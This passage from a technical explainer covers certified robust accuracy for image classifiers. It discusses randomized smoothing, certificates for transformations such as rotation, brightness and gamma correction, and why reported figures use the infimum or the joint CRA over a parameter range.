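# Certified robust accuracy over a parameter range: why the infimum is reported, and how the radius and range affect comparisons

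## What a robustness certificate says and how it is computed

Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the fraction of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that changes of a stated kind cannot alter the label. A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Neural networks label ordinary test images well, but an adversary can usually alter a correctly labelled image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network outputs a different label. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

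Empirical defenses make known attacks fail more often, usually by training the network on adversarial examples, but they do not rule out a better attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how stronger adversaries broke most earlier heuristic defenses. A certified defense includes a procedure that, for a given input, either proves that the prediction stays the same under every change in a stated set or returns no proof. The proof is called a certificate, and the set of changes is called its perturbation set.

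A certificate concerns one input, so a single changed prediction inside the certified set is enough to refute it, as Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. By contrast, no single adversarial example contradicts a reported accuracy of 60% under attack, because that figure already allows for failures on the other 40% of inputs. A certificate does not establish that the prediction is right. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image never changes its answer, so it would have a certificate of any size on every picture of a dog. CRA therefore counts an input only if the classifier labels it correctly and the certificate exists.

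### Perturbation sets

The most common sets of allowed perturbations limit how far pixel values may move. If an image is a list x of pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the perturbation δ is the list of amounts added to them. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value in the list, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Radii in the two norms can't be compared directly. On a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, moving every value by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

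Other perturbation sets consist of image transformations such as rotation, brightening, blur or translation. A function φ(x, β) returns the image x transformed according to the parameter β, which is an angle for rotation, an amount added to every pixel for brightness, a kernel radius for blur, and a pair of distances for translation. The identity parameter β0 leaves the image unchanged, so φ(x, β0) = x. It is 0 for a rotation angle or a brightness shift, and 1 for a contrast factor that multiplies the pixels.

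*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversary who can pick any parameter from a set fixed in advance, and can do nothing else. The adversary controls only one or two numbers instead of thousands of pixel values, but can still do a lot of damage. Random brightness changes within ±40% cut one classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Norm-based certificates help little here. Rotating a picture of a car by ten degrees leaves the car recognizable but changes nearly every pixel, and puts the image far outside any ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball that current methods can certify.

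### Three accuracies for one perturbation set

Ideally, we would know a classifier's true robust accuracy, which is the fraction of test inputs it labels correctly under every change in a given perturbation set. Computing it requires finding, for each input, the change that minimizes the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. Solving this problem exactly for a neural network is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so the true robust accuracy usually remains unknown.

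Two other numbers enclose it. An attack searches for a harmful change and may miss one that exists, so the accuracy that survives an attack is an upper bound. A certification procedure may decline an input that is in fact robust, so the certified accuracy is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a particular attack

The gap between the bounds depends on the network and the perturbation strength. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both bounds for a network tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The attack is AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks. The network classifies 81.1% of unperturbed images correctly.

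| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

At the largest radius, the true figure could be anywhere in a band 22 points wide, and the band can be much wider than that. Melis and colleagues trained one network on adversarial examples and used it as a teacher for a second network that they also trained for certification. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the teacher kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its certified accuracy was about zero because the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds each. The student kept 68.39% under attack and reached 65.08% certified. The teacher's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0% to 72%, while the student's is proven to be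 at least 65% and is at most 68%. These figures don't show which network is more robust.

Part of the gap comes from the certification procedure, not the network. Given enough time, an exact (or "complete") procedure determines whether a harmful change exists for each input. A conservative ("incomplete") one runs faster but sometimes fails to certify an input for which no harmful change exists. Terminology also varies between papers. Lai and colleagues use "empirical robust accuracy" for the accuracy under attack, whereas *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the same phrase for the fraction of inputs that a verifier has proved robust, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy rather than an upper bound.

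### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a certified defense that works with any classifier, however large, because it treats the classifier as a black box. It builds a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f and a smoothing scale σ, and its certificates apply to g rather than f. Given an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of x.

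No one can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates them:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, classify each with f, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them receive the candidate label. The fresh draw keeps the choice of candidate from inflating the count.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A, the true probability that f gives the candidate label under noise.
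4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with probability p to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, so no change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below 0.64 can alter g's label. With the same σ, the radius would be 1.16 for p_A = 0.99 and 0.13 for p_A = 0.6.

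The formula follows from a worst-case argument. An adversary who adds δ to the image moves the centre of the noise cloud by δ. The procedure uses only one fact about f, which is that it gives the top label on at least a share p_A of the original cloud. Of all the functions consistent with this fact, the worst case splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, that function still gives the top label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). The label is safe as long as this probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of norm 0.5 leaves the top label with at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, of the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that no method can certify a larger ball from the vote shares alone.

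The confidence bound in step 3 is usually the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) restates it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, where k of n copies receive the candidate label. The accepted chance of an overestimate is α, customarily 0.001. If 90% of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.63. For the same classifier and the same 90% agreement, using 1,000 copies, as *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) does, lowers the bound to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56. Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius, known as the certification ceiling.

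The formula above assumes that every vote not cast for the top label might go to a single rival. A more general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), uses an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's share. It can certify an input whose top label wins with less than half the vote, which the simpler formula cannot, but it requires bounding several vote shares at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show that some earlier work split the error allowance α among those bounds incorrectly, so the stated confidence did not hold.

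Each certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α over the random draws. It applies to the ideal g, but a deployed system estimates g's output from a limited number of samples. An adversary can choose a change inside the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied, and the system will then often abstain. Although the theorem makes no assumption about f, a network trained without noise tends to classify noisy copies of the same image inconsistently, so useful radii normally require training with noise. Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time.

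### Smoothing over a transformation parameter

The same argument works for transformations if the noise goes into the parameter instead of the pixels. A defence against brightness changes classifies many copies of the image, each with a random brightness shift drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and counts the votes as before. An adversary who first brightens the image by b only moves the mean of those shifts from 0 to b. |b| therefore replaces ‖δ‖₂, and R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) becomes a radius in units of brightness. *GSmooth* (2022) derives a certified radius in parameter space in this way for translation and Gaussian blur.

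This works because a random shift applied after the adversary's shift is equivalent to a single shift. A transformation is resolvable if applying it twice always has the same effect as applying it once with a parameter that is a smooth function of the two original parameters. For brightness, that function is addition. Li and colleagues show that the parameters also add for Gaussian blur, when measured by the squared kernel radius, and for translation, when reflected image content fills the vacated edge. They also found that other noise distributions, each with its own radius formula, can do better than the Gaussian. For example, exponential noise certifies more for blur, whose parameter is never negative.

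Rotation is not resolvable, because a rotated pixel rarely lands on the pixel grid and software has to interpolate between neighbours. An image rotated by 15 degrees twice therefore differs slightly from one rotated by 30 degrees once. For such transformations, Li and colleagues return to pixel noise. They certify the image at many sampled angles and then prove that every other angle in the interval yields an image within the certified ℓ2 radius of a sampled one.

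### Deterministic verification

Another family of methods uses no random sampling. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, built a tool of this kind for networks that detect runways during aircraft landings, an application for which they judged the guarantees of randomized smoothing insufficient. For each pixel, the tool computes a lower and an upper limit on its value that hold at every rotation angle in an interval; each limit is a linear function of the angle. A verifier then carries these limits through the network layer by layer, keeping them wide enough to enclose every possible value, until it has limits on the score of each class. If the lower limit for the correct class exceeds the upper limit for every other class, no angle in the interval can change the prediction. The limits also enclose many images that no rotation produces, so the check can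 fail on an input that is robust. Splitting the interval into smaller pieces makes it fail less often. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest version, uses constant limits. These are loose, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that training networks against them currently gives the best certified results.

For norm-based perturbations, Lai and colleagues use a deterministic method that needs less computation. They build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate L, its Lipschitz constant. If the correct class's score exceeds the next-highest score by a margin M, the prediction holds for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below M/(√2·L). With M = 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 0.71, and computing it takes a single pass through the network.

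### Certified robust accuracy at one strength

Whichever method supplies the certificates, the count is the same. At a strength r,

CRA(r) = (number of test inputs with a correct label and a certificate at strength r) ÷ (number of test inputs)

An input counts as a failure if it is misclassified, however large its certificate, or if the procedure abstains on it. For a transformation, the strength is a parameter value β, which the certificate must cover. With randomized smoothing, the result is strictly speaking an approximation, because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. At α = 0.001 and 500 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5.

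One ImageNet classifier from Cohen and colleagues, smoothed with σ = 0.5, labels 57% of unperturbed images correctly. Its CRA is 37% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and 19% at a radius of 2.0. The classifier, test images and certificates are the same in both cases, and only the required radius differs. A CRA is therefore incomplete without its perturbation strength, and a CRA for a range of strengths needs a rule for combining the values, such as taking their infimum or computing a joint CRA.

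## What the infimum over a parameter range measures

General Lipschitz, the smoothing method of Korzh and colleagues, certifies images against transformations such as contrast changes and translation. The paper maps the CRA in colour for three pairs of parameters. On the contrast-and-brightness map, the colour of each point gives the CRA for one combination of contrast factor and brightness shift. The results table gives a single number, 0.62, for the whole range of contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and brightness shifts from −0.4 to 0.4. According to the maps' caption, this number is the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the CRAs on the map. The evaluation used 500 test images, so at least about 310 are correctly classified and certified at every point of the map. The infimum alone does not show whether they are the same images at each point.

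Other papers report CRA at the edge of a range without using the word "infimum". Li and colleagues give 51.6% on ImageNet for Gaussian blur with a squared kernel radius of up to 36, which is the share of images correctly classified and certified up to that value. If every image certified at the edge is also certified at all milder values, CRA is lowest at the edge, so the edge value equals the infimum. An ℓ2 radius has one edge, but a range of angles has two, one on each side of the identity parameter. CRA may differ between them, and the infimum is then the lower of the two edge values.

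### Why the lowest value

The lowest value is reported because the attacker chooses the parameter. Suppose CRA falls linearly from 90% at 0° to 30% at 30°. The average over this range is 60%, but if the attacker rotates every image by 30°, only 30% of them have a guarantee. The infimum is 30%, so CRA is at least 30% at whatever angle in the range the attacker picks.

An average over the range would be informative if the parameter were random, and some certificates assume it is. Li and colleagues compare their rotation results on ImageNet with those of an earlier method, DistSPT, whose 16% certified robust accuracy holds only against random rotations within ±30°. Their own 30.4% holds against every rotation in that interval, including the worst one for each image.

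### Infimum and joint CRA

Let B be the parameter range and n the number of test inputs. For each β in B, let C(β) be the certified set at β, which contains the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificate covers β. Writing |C| for the number of inputs in a set C, we can define three quantities:

- CRA(β) = |C(β)| / n
- infimum over B = the lowest value of CRA(β) for any β in B
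- joint CRA over B = |{inputs that belong to C(β) for every β in B}| / n

To find the infimum, one counts at each parameter value and takes the lowest count, whereas for the joint CRA one first discards every input that lacks a certificate at one or more values in the range and then counts once. An infimum need not be attained in general, but here some β in B always attains it, because CRA on n inputs can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and any collection of these values has a smallest member.

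Papers do not always distinguish the two. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, certify images against gamma correction, which raises every pixel value between 0 and 1 to a power γ. Values of γ below 1 brighten the image, values above 1 darken it, and the identity parameter, 1, leaves it unchanged. In the main text, they define certified accuracy at γ as the share of correctly classified images whose certificates contain γ, which is CRA(γ). In an appendix table, certified accuracy is the share of correctly classified images whose certificates contain a whole interval, which is a joint CRA. One entry is 0.63 on ImageNet for γ from 0.100 to 2.68.

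### The joint CRA never exceeds the infimum

The proof is short. An input that counts towards the joint CRA belongs to C(β) for every β in B. The set J of such inputs is therefore contained in each C(β) and can't be larger than any of them, including the smallest. Dividing by n gives

joint CRA ≤ infimum over B.

Equality holds exactly when the smallest certified set lies inside all the others. To see this, let β\* be a parameter value that attains the infimum.

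- If C(β\*) lies inside every other C(β), then each of its inputs belongs to all the certified sets. So J = C(β\*), and the two figures are equal.
- If the two figures are equal, then J and C(β\*) have the same number of members. Since J is contained in C(β\*) and both are finite, they are the same set. Every member of C(β\*) therefore belongs to all the other certified sets.

Certified sets meet this condition if they are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other, because the smallest then lies inside all of them. Sets can also meet the condition without being nested. For example, among {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, neither of the last two contains the other, but {1} lies inside both, so the infimum and the joint CRA both count one input.

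When the figures differ, the gap is the share of inputs that hold a certificate at β\* but lack one somewhere else in the range. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, derive a similar decomposition for a binary classifier that must withstand perturbations in two norms. The share of inputs that fail under at least one norm equals the error under the harder norm plus the "alignment error", which is the share of inputs that withstand the harder norm but fail under the easier one. The alignment error is zero if every input that fails under the easier norm also fails under the harder one. At the other extreme, every input fails under exactly one norm. If half the inputs fail under each, accuracy is 50% under each norm but 0% when an input must withstand both.

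### An example with ten images

Suppose a classifier labels all ten images in a test set correctly, and the range is all rotations from −30° to +30°. Each certificate covers an unbroken interval of angles around 0°, which may extend further on one side than the other.

| Number of images | Certificate reaches −30° | Certificate reaches +30° |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |

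Eight images are certified at −30° and eight at +30°, though not all the same ones. At least eight are certified at every angle in between, because a certificate that reaches either edge also covers the angles on the way there. The infimum is therefore 80%. Only six images are certified over the entire range, so the joint CRA is 60%.

An attacker who rotates all ten images by the same angle finds two unprotected at −30° and a different two at +30°. An attacker who can choose the angle for each image separately finds all four.

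### Two adversaries

The infimum is a guarantee against an adversary who must pick one parameter for the whole test set. The joint CRA is a guarantee against an adversary who may pick a different one for each input. If 1ᵢ(β) equals 1 when input i belongs to C(β) and 0 otherwise, the difference lies in the order of two operations:

- infimum = minimum over β of (average over i of 1ᵢ(β))
- joint CRA = average over i of (minimum over β of 1ᵢ(β))

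Both are lower bounds on accuracy, since an input without a certificate may still be robust.

Research on universal perturbations makes the same distinction. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every input. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) describe both adversaries using the training loss, which is high when the classifier does badly on an input. Training against a universal perturbation reduces the maximum over perturbations of the expected loss. Training against perturbations made for each input reduces the expectation of the maximum loss, which is at least as large. Xu and Singh also prove a chain of inequalities for adversaries between these two cases. If the adversary may choose a separate perturbation for each input, but only from those that fool at least k inputs, the expected loss never decreases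 as k falls. It is closest to the universal case when k is the number of inputs that the worst universal perturbation fools. At k = 1, it is similar to the ordinary case, where the adversary chooses freely for each input.

The choice of adversary has a large effect on training. Xu and Singh trained a network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, exposing each image only to perturbations computed for other images in the same batch. It classified 63.12% of unperturbed images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 39.88% against universal perturbations. They then also exposed each image to the perturbation computed for it, which is a stronger attack than a universal perturbation. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by almost 13 points to 50.24%, while certified accuracy against universal perturbations rose only to 40.06%.

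Their certified figure is an average of lower bounds over groups of five test images, so it is not quite an infimum over the test set. For each group, the verifier finds a lower bound on accuracy when all five images receive the same perturbation. This corresponds to an adversary who picks one perturbation per group. Such an adversary is at least as strong as one who picks a single perturbation for the whole test set, and at most as strong as one who picks a perturbation for each image. In the ten-image example, the result would depend on the grouping. If the two images that lack a certificate at −30° are in one group and the two that lack one at +30° are in the other, the adversary picks a different angle for each group and the guarantee is 60%. If each group contains one image of each kind, the guarantee is 80%.

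Xu and Singh argue that universal perturbations are often the more realistic threat, because many attackers cannot compute a new perturbation for every input in real time. They also warn that considering only universal perturbations, which are a weaker attack, gives a false sense of security where attacks on single inputs are feasible. Image transformations have only one or two parameters, so computing such an attack is seldom an obstacle. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the adversary can choose the parameters separately for each image, so the joint CRA is the appropriate measure. The infimum is enough for a disturbance that affects all images alike, such as a camera mounted at an unknown angle.

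### What two edge values reveal about the joint CRA

Many papers publish CRA values without listing which images they count, so a reader may know the CRA at each edge of a range but not the overlap between the two sets. Suppose that a fraction a of the test inputs holds a certificate at the lower edge and a fraction b at the upper edge, and that each certificate covers everything between the identity parameter and the edge it reaches. The joint CRA is then the fraction in both sets, and it satisfies

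max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint CRA ≤ min(a, b).

The upper bound is the infimum. The lower bound holds because a + b counts the inputs in both sets twice, so the overlap equals a + b minus the fraction in at least one set, which is at most 1. In the ten-image example, a = b = 0.8, so the joint CRA had to lie between 60% and 80%. It is exactly 60% because every image is in at least one set.

Accuracy on unperturbed inputs gives a tighter lower bound on the joint CRA. A misclassified input belongs to neither set, so if the classifier labels a fraction c of the unperturbed inputs correctly, the joint CRA is at least a + b − c. With c = 0.9 and a = b = 0.7, the lower bound rises from 40% to 50%.

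These bounds assume the worst possible overlap, and measured gaps can be much smaller. Jiang and colleagues report both kinds of figure for networks that must withstand perturbations in three norms. The three norms serve as three parameter values, and the paper's "union certified accuracy" is the joint CRA over them. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for three of their training methods, in per cent.

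| Training method | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | Lowest of the three | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-Random | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 29.3 |

For CURE-Random, one in seven of the images certified under the ℓ2 norm is not certified under at least one other norm. The lowest single-norm figures for CURE-Random and CURE-Scratch are nearly equal, at 28.0% and 28.1%, but CURE-Scratch's joint figure is 2.3 points higher. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the joint figure equals the lowest single-norm figure for six of the seven networks in the paper. So for each of those six networks, up to rounding, the images certified under its weakest norm were also certified under the other two. The gap between the two figures therefore varies with the network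 and the data, and without the joint figure a reader can only bound it.

### Why the two figures coincide for General Lipschitz

The infimum that Korzh and colleagues report is also a joint CRA. The paper does not state this, but it follows from the form of their main theorem. Let h_c(x) be the probability that the smoothed classifier gives the correct class c for the untransformed image x, and suppose that it exceeds one half. The theorem says that the prediction on x holds at β, and along the path from the identity parameter to β, if

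ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − h_c(x)).

The function ĝ bounds how much damage the transformation can do as its parameter moves to β, and ξ is an increasing function that converts probabilities to the same scale. The left side depends on the parameter but not on the image, while the right side increases with h_c(x) and depends on the image only through that value. Korzh and colleagues call the procedure "sample-agnostic" because they compute ĝ and ξ once for a given network and transformation and use them for every image.

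Each parameter value β therefore sets a threshold t(β), and an image x is certified at β exactly when h_c(x) exceeds t(β). For any two parameter values with t(β₁) ≤ t(β₂), every image certified at β₂ is also certified at β₁, so C(β₂) is contained in C(β₁). The certified sets are nested, and the joint CRA equals the infimum.

For example, for a brightness shift β and Gaussian noise of scale σ, the condition reduces to |β| < σΦ⁻¹(h_c(x)), where the right side is the smoothing radius in units of brightness. With σ = 0.3, an image with h_c(x) = 0.95 is certified for shifts up to 0.49 in either direction, and an image with h_c(x) = 0.85 is certified for shifts up to 0.31. Every shift certified for the lower-confidence image is also certified for the higher-confidence one.

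The argument also covers ranges with several parameters. On the contrast-and-brightness map, a darker image with high contrast and a brighter one with low contrast lie in quite different directions from the identity parameter, but the function ĝ assigns a single number to each, so their certified sets are still nested. The 310 or so images certified at the worst point of the map are therefore certified at every other point too.

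In practice, a lower confidence bound replaces h_c(x). This preserves the nesting as long as each image keeps the same bound for all parameter values. If the bound were recomputed from fresh copies of the image for each β, an image near a threshold might be certified at a demanding value but not at an easier one. The nesting also depends on all images sharing ĝ and ξ. If each image had its own ĝ and ξ, one could be certified further towards low contrast and another further towards high contrast, as in the example of the ten rotated images.

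### Which other methods have nested certified sets

The same reasoning applies to any method whose certificate for each image is determined by a single number. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends Gaussian smoothing to transformations whose parameters add when the transformations are composed. Its theorem gives each image one radius and certifies the image for all parameters with a smaller norm. The certificate depends on p_A and p_B only through this radius. An image with a larger radius is therefore certified at every parameter where an image with a smaller radius is, so the certified sets are nested.

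The rotation certificates of Li and colleagues have no such structure. They depend on the image's vote shares at every sampled angle and on how much the image changes between those angles, so no single number per image determines them. One photograph may get confident votes at all angles to the left and a weak vote at one angle to the right, while another shows the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues certify the interval from −30° to +30° as a whole, so their 30.4% on ImageNet is a joint CRA. An evaluator who certified each half of the interval separately and reported the lower result could get a higher number from the same classifier.

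### The gamma-correction rows

Korzh and colleagues split their gamma-correction results at a factor of 1, which leaves the image unchanged, with one row for factors from 0.5 to 1 and another for factors from 1 to 2. The rival method, by Muravev and Petiushko, smooths with random gamma factors from a Rayleigh distribution, which is skewed and covers positive numbers.

| Range of γ | General Lipschitz | Muravev and Petiushko |
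|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

An attacker who may either brighten or darken the image can use any value from 0.5 to 2, but the table has no entry for that whole range. If both rows describe the same classifier and test images, each method's infimum over the whole range is the lower of its two values, 0.66 for General Lipschitz and 0.54 for the rival. The general bounds place the joint CRA between 0.32 and 0.66 for General Lipschitz and between 0.15 and 0.54 for the rival. These intervals overlap, so the bounds alone do not show which method has the higher joint CRA.

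General Lipschitz has a joint CRA of 0.66. Its certified sets at the two edges are nested and about equal in size, so they contain practically the same 330 images.

For the rival method, the answer depends on the form of its certificates. An image's certificate covers all factors between γ₁ and γ₂. In the simpler version of the theorem, which uses 1 − p_A as the bound on the runner-up's share, these limits are

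γ₁ = √(log p_A / log ½) and γ₂ = √(log(1 − p_A) / log ½).

Both endpoints depend only on p_A. As p_A rises, γ₁ falls and γ₂ rises, so the interval widens at both ends. It runs from 0.57 to 1.52 for p_A = 0.8 and from 0.39 to 1.82 for p_A = 0.9. The certified sets are therefore nested, even though the intervals are lopsided. A certificate covers 0.5 when p_A exceeds 0.841 and covers 2 when p_A exceeds 0.9375. Every image certified at 2 is also certified at 0.5, so the joint CRA over the whole range is 0.54. The seven-point difference between the two rows comes from images with p_A between the two thresholds.

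The fuller version of the theorem bounds the runner-up's share p_B separately, so p_A and p_B together determine the two ends of an image's interval, and the certified sets need not be nested. Solving the theorem's equations gives an interval from about 0.47 to 1.73 for an image with p_A = 0.51 and p_B = 0.01, and from about 0.45 to 1.72 for an image with p_A = 0.87 and p_B = 0.13. Neither interval contains the other. In a test set of these two images, CRA would be 50% at both γ = 0.46 and γ = 1.72, but the joint CRA over that range would be zero.

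This possibility does not affect the range from 0.5 to 2. With the Rayleigh distribution written out, the fuller certificate covers 2 when (1 − p_A)^¼ + p_B^¼ < 1, and it covers 0.5 when p_A⁴ + (1 − p_B)⁴ > 1. The first condition implies the second:

1. Write u for p_B^¼. The first condition then gives p_A > 1 − (1 − u)⁴. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, it also gives u < ½.
2. For u between 0 and ½, 1 − (1 − u)⁴ is at least 1.875u, so p_A⁴ is more than 12u⁴ whenever u is positive.
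3. The amount by which (1 − p_B)⁴ falls short of 1 is at most 4p_B, which is 4u⁴. The sum p_A⁴ + (1 − p_B)⁴ therefore exceeds 1. If u = 0, it exceeds 1 because p_A is positive.

Whichever version produced the published figures, the images certified at 2 are also certified at 0.5, so the rival's joint CRA is 0.54. General Lipschitz leads by 12 points over the full range under both summaries. The split rows did not hide a gap here, but confirming this required the formulas behind both methods.

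Assuming comparable test images, the 0.54 cannot come from the classifier that Muravev and Petiushko evaluated on ImageNet. They report a joint CRA of 0.63 for the much wider range of 0.100 to 2.68, and widening the range cannot raise the joint CRA of a fixed classifier on a fixed test set. The smoothing distribution may explain the discrepancy. Muravev and Petiushko set the Rayleigh scale to about 0.85 so that the median factor is 1, whereas Korzh and colleagues list a scale of 0.1 for both gamma rows. The 12-point lead therefore applies to the classifiers that Korzh and colleagues tested, and a differently trained version of the rival method might narrow or reverse it.

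## When a certificate at one strength covers all weaker ones

Computing an infimum directly would require computing CRA at infinitely many parameter values. An evaluator can skip most of them if certification is monotone, meaning that a certificate at one strength also covers all weaker strengths in the same direction. CRA then never rises as the strength grows, so its lowest value lies on the boundary of the range. Monotonicity depends on how a method produces its certificates, and it fails in several common set-ups.

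### Balls and intervals

A certificate of radius R covers every perturbation with a norm below R, so it also covers every smaller ball. An image with a certified radius of 0.64 counts towards CRA at radii of 0.25 and 0.5 but not at 0.75. *GSmooth* defines certified accuracy this way, counting a correctly labelled image at every radius below its certified one. This count never rises as the required radius grows, so the infimum of CRA over all radii from 0 to 0.5 is the CRA at 0.5.

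Some theorems cover only perturbations of one exact size, so a separate proof must show that checking the largest size is enough. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) treats an input as a matrix and lets the adversary change up to r rows. Its basic theorem gives a lower bound on the correct class's probability for one particular altered matrix. This bound falls as the number of changed rows grows, so a check at exactly r rows also covers every smaller number.

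A proof that the prediction holds at every angle from −30° to 30° also covers any smaller interval inside that range, such as −10° to 10° or 5° to 20°. So if every image's certificate is an interval containing the identity parameter, an evaluator has to check only the two edges of the range.

### The General Lipschitz theorem

The inequality that Korzh and colleagues check at a parameter value β covers the whole path from the identity parameter β0 to β. In their proof, they track h(β), the probability that the smoothed classifier assigns the image transformed with parameter β to a given class, or to any of a group of classes.

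1. **Bound the slope.** When β moves, h changes at a rate that depends on the base classifier, of which the proof uses only the current value of h. It therefore assumes the worst classifier with that value. This classifier assigns the class to the noisy images whose likelihood grows fastest as β moves, until their total probability reaches h. The resulting rate depends only on h and β, and it is at most p(h)g(β). Here g(β) is the highest such rate at β for any h, and p(h) is the largest fraction of that maximum that h can produce at any β.
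2. **Change the scale.** Let ξ be the integral of 1/p, so that ξ has slope 1/p(h). Measured as ξ(h) instead of h, the probability rises at a rate of at most g(β), because p(h) cancels.
3. **Integrate along the path.** Adding up these rates gives ξ(h(β)) − ξ(h(β0)) ≤ ĝ(β), where ĝ(β) is the integral of g along the path.
4. **Apply the bound to the wrong classes.** Let h now be the total probability of all classes other than the correct class c. It starts at 1 − h_c(x), which is below one half, and no other class can win unless it reaches one half. That would take a rise of ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − h_c(x)) on the new scale. If ĝ(β) is smaller than this, the prediction at β is still c.
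5. **Go back along the path.** Since g is never negative, ĝ cannot decrease along the path. At every earlier point it is at most as large as at β, so the inequality holds there as well.

*GSmooth* also bounds a derivative and integrates it, but it uses a single maximum over all parameters instead of a bound that depends on position, so each image gets a ball with one radius. Korzh and colleagues keep g(β) as a function of position, so a certified set can extend further in directions where the transformation does less damage. If all paths are straight, the set is star-shaped, meaning it contains the whole line segment from β0 to each of its points.

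### The ordinary smoothing radius as a special case

Suppose the transformation is a brightness shift and the noise is Gaussian with scale σ. The copies that become more likely fastest as β increases are those with the largest total shift, so the worst classifier simply applies a threshold to the shift. Its probability rises at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(h))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. This rate does not depend on β, so we can set g = 1 and let p(h) be the whole expression. Then ξ(h) = σΦ⁻¹(h) and ĝ(β) = |β|. Because Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(1 − h) = −Φ⁻¹(h), the inequality becomes

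|β| < σΦ⁻¹(h_c(x)),

which is the brightness radius given earlier. For σ = 0.3 and h_c(x) = 0.95, the wrong classes have at most 5% of the vote on the original image. The bound rises to 16% at a shift of 0.2, 38% at 0.4 and 50% at 0.49. A check at 0.4 therefore covers every milder shift in the same direction.

This case can also be used to test an implementation. The pseudocode in Korzh et al. multiplies g at each grid point by the point's distance from β0, then averages the products. For constant g, this gives half of the integral that the theorem requires, because the distance grows from 0 to |β| along the segment. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would certify shifts of up to 2σΦ⁻¹(h_c(x)), twice the valid radius. The analytical derivation in the same paper gives the correct value. The paper does not show which version of the integral produced its published CRA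 values.

### Why a box needs its whole boundary

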